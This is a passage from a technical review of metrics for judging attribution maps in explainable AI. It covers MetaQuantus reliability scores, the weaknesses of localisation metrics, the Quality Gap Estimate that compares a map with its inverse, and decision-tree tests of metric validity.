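The faithfulness average hides a large difference on ImageNet, where Pixel-Flipping scored 0.70 and faithfulness correlation scored 0.48, lower than the metric that never changes. After small changes to the image, attribution methods kept their rank in 71% of cases under Pixel-Flipping but in 34% under faithfulness correlation. Ranking the three methods at random would give 33%. Because the changes to the images were tiny, faithfulness correlation's own random sampling probably caused the changes in rank.

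Localisation metrics, by contrast, are stable but often fail to react. When Hedström and colleagues scrambled the weights of the ImageNet network, pointing game scores got worse in only 3% of cases. On MNIST, the pointing game's four results were exactly 1, 0, 1 and 0, the same as the fake metric's.

Hedström and colleagues blame large target regions, which even a bad map can hit. As evidence, they cite a version of MNIST with digits pasted onto photographs, where the box covers 25% of the image, compared with about 35% in ordinary MNIST. When they disrupted the images, pointing game scores got worse in 53% of cases, compared with 11% on ordinary MNIST. But when they disrupted the weights, scores got worse in only 0.1% of cases, so box size can't be the whole explanation.

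MetaQuantus's counting method may also be partly responsible. It requires the score to get strictly worse, which is impossible if the original map already missed the object. Relevance mass accuracy can fall by any amount, and it fell in 36% of cases when the ImageNet weights were scrambled.

The problem with large targets is more obvious in the satellite images. If a forest fills the whole picture, every pixel is inside the mask, so top-k intersection and rank accuracy are 1 for any attribution map. Klotz and colleagues tested ten metrics, and these two scored lowest, at 0.51 and 0.52.

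MetaQuantus might also help with choosing settings, which would reduce the scope for manipulation. Hedström and colleagues tested faithfulness correlation with three baseline values and four subset sizes. Replacing 102 pixels with the mean did best, but the 12 scores were too similar to give much reason to prefer one setting. Klotz and colleagues found larger differences for IROF on one of their datasets. With the mean as the baseline and the least relevant areas removed first, IROF scored 0.75. With the most relevant areas removed first, it scored 0.64 using the mean, 0.61 using black and 0.58 using uniform noise.

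### A reliable metric can be wrong

Without known correct maps, MetaQuantus can test only whether a metric is consistent, not whether it measures what it is supposed to. Hedström and colleagues state that a reliable metric is not necessarily valid.

An invalid metric could get a very high score. For example, a metric could ignore the attribution map and return the network's probability for the class it originally predicted. A small change to the image barely affects this probability, and a disruptive one, which by definition changes the predicted class, almost always lowers it. All attribution methods would tie, so their ranking would stay the same if ties were always broken in the same way. This metric should score about 0.875, higher than any metric in the ImageNet results.

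Klotz and colleagues gave average sensitivity, a robustness metric, a reliability score of 0.68, the joint second-highest of the ten metrics. Yet it ranked a random map above all five attribution methods on two of the three datasets. Klotz and colleagues explain that a large map of uniform random numbers stays relatively stable on average. The random logit test, with a reliability of 0.60, ranked the random map first on all three datasets, because random maps for two different classes are unrelated.

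Klotz and colleagues propose finding the most reliable metrics first and then using them to choose an attribution method. Someone who did this with average sensitivity alone could end up choosing random numbers over a real attribution method. Including a random map in the comparison, as Klotz and colleagues did, reveals the problem.

Low consistency doesn't always mean a metric is bad. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* evaluates maps that explain a model's uncertainty rather than its prediction. For most of its metrics, different attribution methods led to quite different rankings of the images. The paper points out that the methods may do well on different images, in which case a good metric should produce different rankings.

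### Comparing a map with its inverse

A raw score can also be hard to interpret on its own. The same Pixel-Flipping score might be excellent for one image and average for another, depending on how easily the network's output falls. Eiras-Franco, Hedström and Höhne (2025), in *Evaluate with the Inverse*, address this with the Quality Gap Estimate, which compares each map with its own inverse:

Quality Gap Estimate = score of the map − score of the inverse map

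The inverse map reassigns the same values in reverse rank order, so the pixel with the highest attribution gets the lowest value, the second-highest gets the second-lowest, and so on. For the map 4 3 2 1, the inverse is 1 2 3 4. In the four-feature model f = 4a + 3b + 2c + d, these maps had Pixel-Flipping areas of 15 and 25, so the correct map is better than its inverse by 10. Blücher and colleagues use essentially the same subtraction for Pixel-Flipping, but the Quality Gap Estimate also works with other metrics.

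A large gap suggests that the map is much better than most alternatives. A gap near zero suggests that the order of the pixels hardly matters or that the map is about average. A near-zero gap can be misleading when features overlap. In the model f = 3 × max(a, b) + 2c, removing the features in the order a, c, b gives the worst possible area, 10.5. The reverse order, b, c, a, gives the same area, so the gap is zero and the worst map looks average.

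The usual alternative is to compare a map with a random one, but a single random map may be unusually good or bad by chance. Eiras-Franco and colleagues used two small datasets, with nine and ten features, to test whether the inverse is a better reference. They scored every possible ordering of the features, up to 3,628,800 per input, and checked how well each adjusted score preserved the original ranking. Kendall's rank correlation between the inverse-adjusted and original scores was 0.70 on one dataset and 0.74 on the other. It took more than six random maps to match this, while the inverse requires only one extra evaluation.

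On ImageNet, they sampled 10,000 random maps per photograph. Using the inverse instead of one random map raised the correlation by 0.11 to 0.15 when they removed 32-by-32-pixel blocks, but by only 0.02 to 0.04 when they removed single pixels. The inverse made almost no difference for faithfulness correlation, which they attribute to that metric's instability.

Preserving the original ranking is a strange goal, however, because the unadjusted score already does so perfectly. For the ROC area, if no pixels tie, reversing a map turns an area of A into 1 − A, so the gap is A − (1 − A) = 2A − 1, which is the original score on a different scale. Eiras-Franco and colleagues report that using the inverse instead of a random map improves this metric's correlation by 0.50, but that only means that subtracting a random map's score disturbs the ranking.

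Their test with MetaQuantus is better evidence that the adjustment is useful. On Fashion-MNIST, Pixel-Flipping had a reliability score of 0.58 when compared with a random map and 0.80 when compared with the inverse. Most of the gain came from scores getting worse more consistently after disruptive changes. Reliability hardly changed for the two localisation metrics they tested, rank accuracy and mass accuracy. Quantus includes the Quality Gap Estimate, so users can try it with their own metrics.

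### Testing validity with decision trees

*A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI* (Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover, 2024) criticises MetaQuantus and the earlier checks by Tomsett and colleagues for relying on assumptions about how a good metric should behave. The two sets of assumptions also differ. To test validity more directly, the study uses a model whose reasoning is visible.

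Miró-Nicolau and colleagues trained decision trees on synthetic 128 by 128 pixel images of circles, squares and crosses. A decision tree checks one pixel at a time and follows a branch depending on its value until it reaches a prediction, so the pixels on that path are the ones the model used. The researchers gave each of these pixels a weight based on impurity, a measure of how mixed the training examples are at each branch, and treated the result as a perfect explanation.

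Miró-Nicolau and colleagues then scored these perfect explanations with four faithfulness metrics from Quantus: Region Perturbation, faithfulness correlation, faithfulness estimate and infidelity. They used one dataset with black backgrounds and another with textured ones, where removing pixels makes the images look stranger. None of the metrics gave the explanations a perfect score, and the best was off by 30%. The researchers conclude that current metrics aren't reliable enough for real use.

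This is a more direct test than MetaQuantus, but the reference explanation is questionable. The path shows which pixels the tree checked, not how much each contributed to this prediction. Impurity describes the training data, and its units differ from those of the model's output. Infidelity compares attributions with changes in the output, so it can give a poor score to a map that identifies exactly the right pixels.

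A black baseline can cause a mismatch too, since it leaves a black pixel unchanged even if the tree took a branch because of that pixel. Some of the 30% error may come from the weights or the baseline. A simpler test would check only whether a metric gives higher scores to pixels on the path than to pixels the tree never used, which doesn't require deciding how much each pixel contributed.
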